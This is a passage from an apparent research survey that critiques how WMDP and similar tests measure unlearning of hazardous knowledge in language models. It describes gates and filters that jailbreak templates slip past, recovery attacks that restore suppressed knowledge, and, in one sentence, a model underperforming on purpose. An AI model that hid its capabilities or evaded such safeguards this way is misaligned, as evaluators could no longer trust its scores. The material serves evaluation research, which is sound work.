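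Partial knowledge violates the first assumption. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, notes that students who know a little can make informed guesses. A model that can rule out one wrong option has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly instead of one in four. If it could do that on three quarters of the biology questions but knew none of the answers, it would also score about 31%. The same score therefore fits a model that still knows 105 answers and a model that knows none but can rule out one wrong option on about 950 questions. The first would worry a developer more, because somebody could use those 105 facts directly.

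Changing the order of the options helps to tell these cases apart. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) gave a small open model, gemma-2b-it, each biology question in all 24 possible orders. Its ordinary score was 44.0%, so by the formula it knew about 25% of the answers. It answered only 172 questions (13.5%) correctly in every order. This test is strict, since a model that knows an answer but favours one letter might still get the question wrong in one of the 24 orders. Even so, the formula's estimate was nearly double the share of questions that the model answered reliably, and this was before any unlearning.

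Unlearning can also break the assumption that a model guesses evenly among the letters. When Farrell and colleagues applied RMU to the same model, it answered A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. A model that always answers A gets a score equal to the share of questions whose correct letter is A. If the answer key has equal numbers of each letter, that score is 25%, but the model has not guessed, so the standard error above does not apply. Like the model that picks B for everything, it hasn't tried, on Harding and Sharadin's account.

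A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. Farrell and colleagues tried another way of making gemma-2b-it forget. They found a feature (a pattern in the model's activations) that responds to text about evolution and natural selection, and set it to a negative value whenever it appeared. On a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats, the unaltered model gave the correct option, A, a probability above 0.99. When they made the feature's value negative enough, the model gave option C a probability above 0.99. A model that had lost the answer and had nothing in its place should have spread its probability over the options. When they reordered the options, the altered model answered incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orders and correctly in the other five. Testing only one order would have made the intervention look like either a complete success or a complete failure on this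 question.

### Right answers without the question

A shortcut is a cue in a question or its options that lets a model answer without knowing the subject. *BenchMarker* gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options might choose the can because soda is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three do not break down, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. *BenchMarker* treats only the first route as a serious flaw, because a model that takes the second has in effect answered the question.

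The biology part of WMDP contains many cues that point to the correct answer without any knowledge of biology. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the questions, while O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing it scores 46%. The figures may differ because the two groups measured length or settled ties differently. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct when they appear. Gemma-2b-it chose "All of the above" even when Farrell and colleagues moved it to the top of the list, where nothing is above it. The model answered 172 questions correctly in every order of the options. With the question text deleted, it still answered 39 of those correctly in every order.

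O'Brien and colleagues searched systematically for questions that models can answer from the options alone. They gave three larger models only the four options, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorized the answers, since its training data reportedly end in December 2023, before WMDP's release. All three models were right on 405 questions, 31.8% of the set, whereas three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20.

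The cyber questions have a similar weakness. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 questions after an attempt to bring back knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. The correct option was the longest in 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, and in 14% of the other seven. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that some apparent recovery of knowledge is only a return to test-taking shortcuts, such as choosing the longest option.

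Knowledge of biology can still help a model answer some of the 405 biology questions. One asks what a certain enzyme of the influenza virus does. The correct option is the longest, but it also accurately describes the enzyme's function, so a model that knew some virology could recognize it without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues' scores also suggest that knowledge helps. Choosing the longest option takes no biology, so a model trained without the filtered documents should be able to do it as well as any other. Yet their unfiltered model scored 73.3% on the 405 questions, and their two filtered models scored 56.8% and 49.1%. Much of the success on these questions must have depended on biology, or at least on familiarity with its vocabulary.

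### Two corrected question sets

O'Brien and colleagues made two smaller tests out of WMDP's biology questions. The "robust" set drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868 in their usual format. The fill-in set hides the options. The software shows the model the question alone and measures how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation, then records

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, \dots, a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid q),$$

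where $q$ is the question and $|a|$ is the length of answer $a$. Without the division a long answer would nearly always lose, because each extra token lowers its total probability. The model never sees the options side by side, so it can't look for the odd one out. Chance is still 25%. OpenAI's model o3 picked out 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option, which left 1,076.

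The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | All 1,273 | The 405 shortcut questions | Robust set (868) | Fill-in set (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Same design, weaker filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | about chance |
| Same design, stronger filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | about chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
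| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |

(The row for the stronger filter doesn't quite add up. Its two subset scores imply 39.3% overall.)

The filtered models show why 25% is a poor target for a multiple-choice score. O'Brien and colleagues trained these models without the flagged documents, and the models still scored around 40% on the full set. Some of that must come from ordinary biology and from documents the filter missed, so 40% is not the score of a model that knows nothing. But it is a better guess than 25% at the score of an otherwise normal model that had never been trained on the hazardous material. RMU's 31.2% on Zephyr is well below it. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in much besides the treatment, but the lower score suggests that RMU did more than remove knowledge. It probably also stopped the model from using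 general biology and exam technique on these questions.

A model can also score badly because it has had little practice with exams, and filtering might have removed some exam questions along with the biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice items, screened to exclude the restricted subject. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points, so the filtered model did not score lower because it was unfamiliar with the format.

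The fill-in set, by contrast, can understate what a model knows, because a model may know a fact and still assign a low probability to the test's phrasing of it. Llama 3.1 scores 72.4% on the full exam and 46.3% on the fill-in set, although nobody tried to remove anything from it. By the know-or-guess formula, it knows 63% of the answers on the full exam and 28% on the fill-in set, and there is no good reason to treat either figure as the true one. The choice of test can also change how models compare, as when Gemma-3 beats O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model by eight points on the full exam but ties with it on the fill-in set. A chance-level score on the fill-in set is therefore less affected by shortcuts than one on the full exam, but more affected by awkward wording.

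### The same fact in another form

Unlearning makes the form of the question matter more, because most methods train on one form. Ye, Zhang and Wu tested this in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) with facts about 200 famous people, such as Stephen King's year of birth. They applied several methods to Llama 3 8B and measured how much each one reduced the probability of the correct answer in different forms of question.

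Rejection tuning, which trains a model to say it doesn't know, cut that probability by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and under 6% on multiple choice. The training had used direct questions, and its effect shrank as the test questions became less like them. Gradient ascent, which runs training backwards, was applied to ordinary prose instead. It cut the probability by similar amounts on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions (42% and 49%), but by only 20% on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues explain that such training makes the token "1947" less likely in text about King, but not the letter B. A model that still connects King with 1947 can therefore use that connection to choose B. When they asked for answers spelled out one character at a time, which also changes the tokens, gradient ascent cut the probability by only 15%.

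Ye and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by redirecting the model's internal representation of one person to that of another, so that questions about King draw on facts about Donald Trump. This cut the probability by 71% on direct questions and by 25% on multiple choice. It was the best result in the comparison, but the effect still depended heavily on the question format.

In these experiments, it was harder to make a model fail at multiple choice than at direct questions, so a low multiple-choice score would have been better evidence of forgetting. This finding does not apply to every method. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores than filtering on the robust multiple-choice set but slightly higher scores on the fill-in set, so which method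 looks more thorough depends on the question set.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found sharper disagreement using the first 100 questions from each part of WMDP. They compared Zephyr-7B with two unlearned versions, one treated with RMU and the other with NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent. For each question they looked for a short piece of added text that would draw out the correct answer, and they counted success in three ways:

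- When the correct letter only had to beat the other three letters, as in WMDP's own scoring, both methods lowered the success rate slightly.
- When it had to beat every token the model could produce, both lowered it a great deal.
- When the model had to write out the answer in words, RMU lowered the success rate on biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to raise it above that of the untouched model.

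NPO would seem successful from the second result alone, but would seem to have made matters worse from the third alone.

Even in free-text answers, a change of wording can be mistaken for forgetting. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with TOFU's invented authors. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, a model replied before unlearning that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, it replied that she mainly writes in English. The probability of the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and a measure of word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still gave the same language. The paper calls this "spurious unlearning" and explains that the probabilities of all possible replies must sum to 1, so whatever probability training removes from one reply goes to others, mostly those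 that were already likely.

Suppose a model gives the original sentence a probability of 0.6, a paraphrase 0.3 and everything else 0.1 (invented figures). If training cuts the original sentence's probability to 0.06 and the other two keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to about 0.7, so the model is more likely than before to give the fact in other words.

A single letter can't be paraphrased, so multiple choice avoids this problem, but it is very vulnerable to a different failure that the same paper describes. After gradient ascent, another model answered a question about the jobs of an author's parents by repeating the word "always". Its scores for remembering the answer fell to zero, which looks like perfect forgetting. WMDP's scoring software would still record a letter for such a model, so a model that produces nonsense and one that only lacks the knowledge could both score near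 25%. Low MMLU scores would reveal the nonsense if it extended to every subject, but not if it appeared only on text about biology.

### What an average hides

The WMDP score is an average that counts every question equally, regardless of how hazardous the question is. A biology question about which animal researchers used in a study of chronic kidney disease carries as much weight as one about a step in making a dangerous virus. Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, acknowledge that some of its topics, such as buying or synthesizing chemicals, contain questions with "a wide variance in hazard level".

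The consequences are easy to calculate. Suppose that 20 of the 1,273 biology questions cover the knowledge that would help an attacker most, and that a model knows all 20 and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

$$\frac{20 + 0.25 \times 1253}{1273} \approx 26.2\%,$$

well inside the range of 22.6% to 27.4% that a pure guesser would normally land in. A model could know about 40 answers perfectly and still fall inside that range half the time. On the 20 questions alone the result would be impossible to miss, since a guesser would expect five right answers and would get all 20 about once in a trillion tries. The reverse can happen too. The 79 surplus right answers in Zephyr's 31.2% might all concern bats and kidneys, in which case the score overstates the remaining danger.

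A score that combines subjects can hide differences between them. The combined biology and cyber score in *UnlearningSoup* is 29.7% for RMU's Zephyr, and it would also be 29.7% for a model that scored 33.8% in biology and 25% in cybersecurity. A score for a single subject can also combine different kinds of question. *SHRED* (2026) found that keywords from the correct answer occur somewhere in the corresponding forget corpus for 92.9% of the biology questions but only about 46% of the cyber questions. The average cyber score therefore combines questions whose answers the unlearning method had some chance to target with questions on material absent from that corpus. A fall on the second kind might mean that forgetting had spread through the subject as intended, or that the method had damaged the model's handling of anything that resembles code.

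The obvious remedy is to weight each question by how much its answer would help an attacker, or to report the most dangerous questions separately. This requires judging what an attack depends on, and it makes the score less precise. With 20 questions, the standard error for a model that guesses at random is almost 10 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the whole set. Asking each question with its four answer options in all 24 orders would recover some of the lost precision, because a model that is guessing is unlikely to keep choosing the right answer when the order changes.

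### Why researchers still use it

Multiple choice has advantages for this work. Scoring a question takes one pass through the model and a comparison of four numbers, with no need for a human or AI judge. The same model and prompt give the same result next year in another laboratory. Li and colleagues chose the format because it is a common way to test what language models know and they wanted an automatic measure that outside researchers could use while improving their methods. O'Brien and colleagues defend it as a standardized way to test models that have had no training in conversation, which often can't give a tidy answer to an open question. Despite the flaws above, a large difference between models tested in the same way, such as Zephyr's fall from 63.7% to 31.2%, makes it implausible that nothing changed.

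The multiple-choice format also makes its faults easy to find. Anyone can download WMDP, delete the questions and test how often a model picks the right answer from the options alone, which is how O'Brien and colleagues found their 405 flawed items. A private exam marked by experts could have an equally large flaw that outsiders couldn't check for.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers keep the multiple-choice score but publish it in a grid beside results from other forms of the same questions. Most of the checks in this section reuse existing material. Running the options without the question and counting how often the model picks each letter take almost no computing. Testing all 24 orders of the options takes 24 times as much computing as a single run, which is still a small amount.

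## Can a model pass by recognising the subject?

A system can hold every fact about a subject and still score about 25% on WMDP if some part of it recognises the subject of a question and disrupts the answer. Recognising a subject takes far less knowledge than answering questions about it. A postal clerk who knows no chemistry could use vocabulary to pick out and discard most letters about chemistry. Topic detection of this kind is a rival explanation for a low score on any test whose questions share a subject. Rewording the questions or hiding the options doesn't rule it out, because a question about anthrax is still recognisably about anthrax after those changes.

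### Filters that score like unlearned models

The crudest example is a filter that Thaker and colleagues wrote for TOFU, the test with 200 invented authors. It searches the question and the reply for the full name of any forbidden author and, if it finds one, replaces the reply with an apology. It caught every question about the forbidden authors when there were two or ten of them, and with twenty it missed only one question, which gave just a surname. It never blocked a question about the other authors, and the model behind it could still reproduce all 200 biographies.

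WMDP has no such list of names, so Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier to sort hazardous questions from ordinary ones. They took an existing language model, Llama-2-7B, and added one linear layer that turns its activations into a yes or a no. Their first attempt used the articles in WMDP's forget corpus as training material, and the classifier then sorted the exam questions no better than chance, probably because scraped articles look so different from exam questions. Their second attempt used half of the WMDP and MMLU questions themselves. The scores, in per cent, were:

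| | Biology | Cyber | Chemistry | MMLU, all | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Topic classifier, all questions | 32.8 | 40.5 | 38.2 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 66.0 |
| Topic classifier, unseen half | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 66.0 |

In biology the classifier nearly matches RMU, and it does so on questions it had not seen in training. In cybersecurity it barely works. A simple model of such a filter shows how different the two results are. If the filter catches a share $r$ of the questions, a caught question scores like a guess, and the others score as they did before, the expected score is

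$$s = 0.25\,r + a\,(1-r),$$

where $a$ is the accuracy without the filter. A biology score of 32.8% then means that the classifier caught about 80% of the questions, and a cyber score of 40.5% means that it caught only about 18%. Many of the cyber questions ask about a piece of code, which may look much like an ordinary computer science question to a classifier this simple.

The experiment shows that a system that has forgotten nothing can score about 32% on biology, but it doesn't show that RMU works by topic detection. Unlike the classifier, RMU learned from articles and its effect carried over to exam questions. RMU also scored 12 points lower than the classifier on cyber questions and did less damage to conversation, with 7.10 on MT-Bench against the classifier's 6.45. Zephyr's unchanged chemistry score doesn't settle whether RMU detects topics, because a detector for biology and hacking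 would also leave chemistry alone.

A third filter, ECO, did well on WMDP because it had learned to look for the word "college", which has nothing to do with weapons. ECO, the method in the 2024 paper on embedding-corrupted prompts, uses a classifier to flag questions the model should not answer, then scrambles the numerical form in which the model receives them. Thaker and colleagues examined the first version of that paper and found that the classifier had learned from the test questions and ignored the forget corpus. The testing software puts a line naming the topic above every question. For MMLU questions the topic was usually something like "college biology", while for WMDP questions the word "college" never appeared, and the classifier used this difference to sort the two sets perfectly.

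When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line saying which exam each question came from, the classifier sorted only 37% of the questions correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Chatbot users don't include such a line, so the protection would have failed immediately in normal use, and nobody could have known this from the WMDP score.

### One term in a harmless question

The filters above are outside the model, but RMU changes the model's weights, so low scores after RMU might still reflect lost knowledge. Thaker and colleagues tested for other explanations by changing questions that RMU isn't supposed to affect.

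They took MMLU questions and replaced one of the three wrong options, chosen at random, with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. The term appears often in the forget corpus. In a made-up example, a question about which treaty ended the Thirty Years' War would have the Peace of Westphalia, two other treaties and SARS-CoV-2 as its options. The correct answer doesn't change. They left out 265 questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT" because the virus might have become a correct choice.

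The unmodified Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, as expected when one of the wrong options becomes absurd. The RMU version's accuracy fell by 28% across all subjects and by nearly 30% in college biology. These must be percentage points, since Thaker and colleagues describe the result as close to random, and 57.1 minus 28 is about 29.

Before the swap, the RMU model answered these questions well, so it had the facts needed to answer them. An irrelevant term in the options then stopped it from using those facts. RMU trains a model to produce useless activations for text like the forget corpus, and those activations probably disrupt the processing of everything after the term, including the choice of answer. WMDP questions are full of such terms, so the model might fail them whether or not it retains the relevant facts.

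This is the most direct evidence that a model can score low after RMU with its knowledge intact. But the surviving facts were about treaties and cells, which RMU was not meant to remove, so the experiment does not show whether the hazardous facts also survived.

Thaker and colleagues also tried a version of RMU with latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its activations so that unwanted behaviour is harder to bring back. This version did even worse, scoring below chance in every category they tested. The added training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the term.

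A related experiment on TOFU combined a question about a forbidden author, Nikolai Abilov, with one about a permitted author, Adwoa Ampomah, in a single prompt. A model retrained without Abilov failed to name him but named Ampomah correctly. The unlearned models tended to handle both questions the same way. One, trained to prefer refusals, declined the whole prompt. ECO classified the prompt as harmless and named both authors. Both systems seem to have classified the prompt as a whole, whereas a model that lacked only the facts about Abilov would have failed only the question about him.

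Gradient ascent was an exception. A model treated with it answered the permitted question about as well when it was paired with a forbidden one as when it was asked alone, although its answers were worse overall. Topic detection therefore needs to be tested as an explanation for each method, and a prompt that mixes permitted and forbidden material is an easy way to do this.

### Low scores with the weights unchanged

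Two methods from 2026 leave the model's knowledge in place, because neither changes its weights. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) puts refusal rules into the prompt. The system groups the material to be forgotten into clusters of similar items and has a language model write a one-sentence rule for each cluster. One rule covers requests for detailed instructions on making hazardous chemical or biological agents. The system then measures how close each incoming question is to the clusters. If the question is close, the system adds the three nearest rules and a fifth answer option, E, which the model is told to choose if the question matches a rule. Other questions go to the model as usual.

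If the model chooses E, the system discards the model's other preferences and draws one of A, B, C and D at random. The chance-level score on those questions therefore comes from a random number generator. The formula for a filter's score applies exactly here, and it reproduces the results for the model Qwen3-14B almost to the decimal (all figures in per cent):

| Questions | Accuracy without rules | Share refused | Score the formula predicts | Score reported |
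|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 79.6 | 91.1 | 29.9 | 28.9 |
| Cyber | 57.9 | 88.8 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Chemistry | 59.1 | 96.6 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| MMLU | 74.7 | 2.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

The formula contains only the model's original accuracy and the share of questions that the system recognised, so lost knowledge is not needed to explain the result. On the usual reading of WMDP, the result would still count as excellent unlearning, since RMU in the same comparison left Qwen3-14B with 46.1% in biology and cut its MMLU score to 59.9%. Pan and Wang say that the knowledge is "suppressed by an external rule layer, not erased", and they count it as an advantage that an operator can reverse any act of forgetting by deleting the rules behind it.

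The high refusal rates are also partly due to the set-up. Pan and Wang report 1,273 items of biology material to forget, which is the number of questions in WMDP's biology exam, and the cyber and chemistry figures also match their exams. The system apparently derived its rules from the test questions. It also set the cut-off distance so that at least 95% of those items would count as close. A new question about biological weapons, worded as a real user would word it, might be further away.

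The second method acts on the model's activations. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, also begin by clustering the forget corpus. For each cluster they record the model's average activations at one layer, then subtract the part that these share with its activations on ordinary text. What remains is a direction associated with the unwanted subject. When a question comes in, a small separate model compares it with the clusters. This is the gate. If no cluster is similar enough, the main model runs as normal. If one is, the system changes the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at that layer to

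$$\mathbf{h}' = (\mathbf{h} - \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{v}})\cdot\frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h} - \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the unwanted direction, scaled to a typical size for activations, and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. The fraction restores the original length, so only the direction changes. With invented two-number activations of (3, 4), a $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ of (5, 0) and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the subtraction gives (2, 4), and stretching this back to length 5 gives about (2.24, 4.47). Later layers then work from activations that point away from the subject.

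On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP cyber score from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. Both results are better than the 28.20% and 57.50% that Turani and colleagues report for RMU. They acknowledge that the forgotten content "stays in the parameters", and that anyone who has the weights or removes the stored directions gets the original model back.

Turani and colleagues argue that their method is nonetheless more than a guardrail, and they ran a good control experiment on TOFU to test this. They kept the gate but replaced the change in activations with an instruction to decline. On the two-author task, this version scored 0.003 on forget quality, far below the 0.05 threshold, while the original method, which redirects the activations, scored 0.77. Redirection makes the true answer less probable, whereas an instruction to decline leaves its probability about the same.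 With ten authors, however, redirection scored only 0.0014.

The two systems behave differently when the gate opens, but this has no bearing on removal, because both have the same weights as the model before treatment. Since both pass WMDP with those weights, a pass does not prove that the capability has been removed. This doesn't show that methods which do change the weights fail to remove anything.

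### Forgetting from keywords

Methods that change the weights need little text, which is a clue to whether a model can pass by recognising the subject. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran RMU on Zephyr-7B with random fractions of the forget set. (A coreset is a small part of a data set that works about as well as the whole.) The model's biology score fell from 64.7% to 30.5% with the full set, and to an average of 28.0% over five random draws of 5% of the set. The cyber score after unlearning was 26.4% with the full set and 26.7% with 5%. MMLU fell by one point with the full biology set, by 1.8 points with the 5% samples, and by about 0.6 points in both cyber runs. NPO needed about as little of the forget set.

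The small sets needed more passes. RMU normally goes through its forget set once, but with only 1% of the articles it took more than 70 passes to match the usual result. Choosing the articles at random worked about as well as three methods that were more elaborate, including one that picked the text the model had memorised best.

There are two possible reasons why a small sample suffices. Forgetting may spread from a few documents to a whole body of knowledge, or a few documents may be enough to teach the model to recognise the subject. Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, hoped the first was true. To see which parts of the articles lowered the WMDP score, Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity and discarded the rest. They then ran RMU for 300 passes on the remaining words, which produced most, but not all, of the drop seen with the full articles.

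One of the articles discussed *E. coli*, an enzyme that some strains produce, and the classes of antibiotic that the enzyme makes ineffective. A list of the article's keywords still includes the bacterium and the drugs but leaves out which resists which. Such a list contains little to contradict or overwrite, but it does contain words that one could use to recognise an article on the subject. When Pal and colleagues gave the treated model the opening of a passage about viruses used to deliver vaccines, it continued with a string of "were" and "and", much as the fully treated model produced nonsense.

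The keyword result favours topic detection but doesn't prove it. The keywords stayed in their original order, so some of the links between them may have survived, and the remaining gap in the score suggests that whole sentences contribute something. Pal and colleagues conclude that a few high-impact words drive the effect, and that the benchmark or its scoring method may be surprisingly easy. They suggest that the forget articles overlap so much that most are redundant.

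A model trained on a small forget set may also regain the removed knowledge more easily. After some further training on maths word problems, models treated with NPO on a small sample recovered more biology knowledge, and recovered it faster, than a model treated on the full set. Their WMDP scores had been similar before the further training.

Sun and colleagues' method for forgetting people raises a similar question, although they did not test it on WMDP. They generate 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about a person and train the model to give every option the same probability, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. They also train it to keep its old answers to questions about other people, so that it doesn't give equal probabilities on every question. A model could meet both goals by learning to give equal probabilities whenever it recognises the person's name. It could also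 meet them by losing the facts, since the training lowers the probability of whichever answer the model rated most likely, usually the true one. Equal probabilities on questions that name the person could therefore result from either.

### How far a low score moves the odds

Bayes' rule, introduced earlier for the difference between ordinary and edited models, shows what this does to the evidence. Consider a model that somebody has certainly treated, so that the only question is whether the treatment removed the knowledge or suppressed it. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a careful observer gives removal a probability of 20% before seeing any score. A model that has lost the knowledge would score low with probability 0.95. A model with suppressed knowledge would score low with probability 0.90, because developers tune their methods until the score comes down and drop the ones that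 don't get there. Then

$$P(\text{removal} \mid \text{low}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.19}{0.91} \approx 0.21.$$

The low score raises the probability of removal from 20% to about 21%. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 51%. The change is small whatever the prior, because it depends on the ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, which is close to 1. A larger exam doesn't help either, because more questions would only confirm that the score is low, which was not in doubt.

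The most debatable figure is 0.90. Someone who thinks suppression is hard, and that only half of suppressed models would score low, would raise their estimate from 20% to 32%. That view was reasonable when refusal training was the main alternative, since WMDP's scoring ignores refusals. It is harder to defend now that a linear classifier, a set of rules in a prompt and a rotation of activations have all lowered WMDP scores while leaving the knowledge in place. A model that underperforms on purpose would also score low while keeping its knowledge, and nobody could distinguish that case from the others by the score.

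The score is much stronger evidence against a third possibility, that nobody changed anything. The untouched Zephyr-7B answers 63.7% of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. A score of 31.2% is some 24 standard errors lower, which is too far for an untouched model to fall by chance if it receives the questions directly.

Suppose an outsider hears that a company has treated its model but isn't sure whether to believe it. The outsider starts with probabilities of 30% for no treatment, 14% for removal and 56% for suppression, which keeps the same one-to-four ratio between the last two. After a low score, the probability of no treatment falls to nearly zero, and the other two rise to about 21% and 79%. Removal gains seven points only because the company turned out to have done something, and the ratio of removal to suppression hardly changes.

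Even this conclusion applies to the tested system and not necessarily to the model inside it. Pan and Wang left Qwen3-14B unchanged and placed rules in front of it. A tester with access only to the finished product couldn't tell from the low score whether the change was in the weights or in the software around them.

### Where blocking the subject may be enough

A company that keeps its weights private could reply that it only needs a filter that recognises every dangerous request, and doesn't need to remove the capability. Thaker and colleagues largely agree. They consider it reasonable to inspect and modify queries or outputs when users can't access the weights, and think this may work better in practice than retraining. They recommend the terms "censorship" or "alignment" when the target is a general topic, and "unlearning" only for removing the influence of particular training data.

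Blocking also has practical advantages. It does less damage to the model's other abilities. The MMLU score was 73.3% with Pan and Wang's rules and 59.9% with RMU. An auditor can also read a rule and correct it. Developers often compress a finished model by storing its weights less precisely, and Turani and colleagues point out that this rounding can bring back content that training had suppressed. Their method avoids this because it takes its measurements from the compressed model.

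The reply is sound, but the developer now has to show that the gate recognises dangerous requests in whatever form people send them. WMDP is a weak test of that because its questions are in English, stay on one subject and are openly about it. Pan and Wang took a linear classifier modelled on Thaker and colleagues' work and tested it on translated questions about two TOFU authors. It caught all of the questions in English and 20% of them in Russian. Pan and Wang's own rules caught all the Russian questions and 97.5% of the Chinese ones, but in Chinese they also blocked 32% of the harmless questions.

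Disguised questions are also more likely to get past the gate. When Turani and colleagues put forbidden questions in seven common jailbreak templates (standard texts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions), the share that triggered their gate fell from 86% to 74%. A question that doesn't trigger the gate goes to the original model, which still has all its knowledge. The main weakness of blocking compared with removal is that it works only when the gate recognises the question. If the knowledge had been removed, a missed question would do no harm.

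A model that blocks requests by recognising their subject can also fail on harmless ones, such as a doctor's ordinary question that mentions SARS-CoV-2 in passing. MMLU seldom shows these failures because so few of its questions mention anything near the restricted subject. A company that relies on blocking would need to measure how often its system fails on such requests, as well as how often it stops dangerous ones.

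A developer who publishes the weights can't give this reply, and Turani and colleagues say that in this case their method complements removing the capability from the weights but doesn't replace it.

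## Does the knowledge come back when the model is pushed?

A model that suppresses its hazardous knowledge can get the same WMDP score as one that has lost it. Recovery tests try to tell the two apart by changing the prompt, the activations or the weights and asking the questions again. According to *K-Bench* (2026), unlearning methods that alter a model's weights are based on the assumption that its answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. Recovery tests showed that this assumption was wrong for most of the methods below.

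A higher score after the push doesn't by itself show that the model had kept the knowledge, because the model could have learned it from the further training. A good recovery test therefore needs a control, such as the same push applied to a model that never had the knowledge.

### What RMU left in Zephyr

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU. For comparison they treated two more copies of Zephyr themselves, one with NPO and one with refusal training on the same subjects. The untouched model answers 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The treated models' scores, in per cent, were:

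| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any push | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After training on ten harmless samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After training on five samples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| With an edit to the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| With an optimised string before each question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| With a small share of the weights deleted | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

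The refusal-trained model's low first score is surprising, because WMDP's scoring gives a model no way to refuse. Training the model to decline these questions still brought its score two points below RMU's and also lowered its MMLU score by more than eight points. A score near chance therefore doesn't even distinguish unlearning from refusal training, the safeguard that Li and colleagues wanted unlearning to improve on.

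The activation edit shows that the facts were still in the weights of RMU models, which Li and colleagues' own checks had left open. They had trained probes on the models' activations and found almost no trace of the right answers. Łucki and colleagues read the activations in a different way and did little better, at 31.8%. They then measured the average difference that RMU had made to the activations at each layer, and removed it while the model ran. The score rose to 64.7%, level with the untouched model, without any change to the weights. The probes had missed the facts because RMU's disturbance kept the later layers from using them.

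The ten harmless samples came from the retain set, which covers general biology and leaves out the hazardous papers. Training on them barely changed MMLU scores. After training on 1,000 such samples, all three models recovered fully.

NPO withstood most of these tests better than the other methods, and Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in it, but the evidence for depth is modest. NPO had already lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, and the 1,000 harmless samples restored its biology score as completely as they did for the other methods.

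### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that the true date had been 1949, and that a developer had trained a model on that date and then made it unlearn the fact. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should look the same in both histories, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

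$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $I$ the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells nothing about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it experimentally. They collect unrelated facts and split them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. After making the model unlearn both groups, they retrain it on $T$ and test it on $V$. One of their sets consists of events and the years they happened. The fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't reveal that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If retraining on $T$ brings back the Pac-Man date, that date must still have been in the model's weights.

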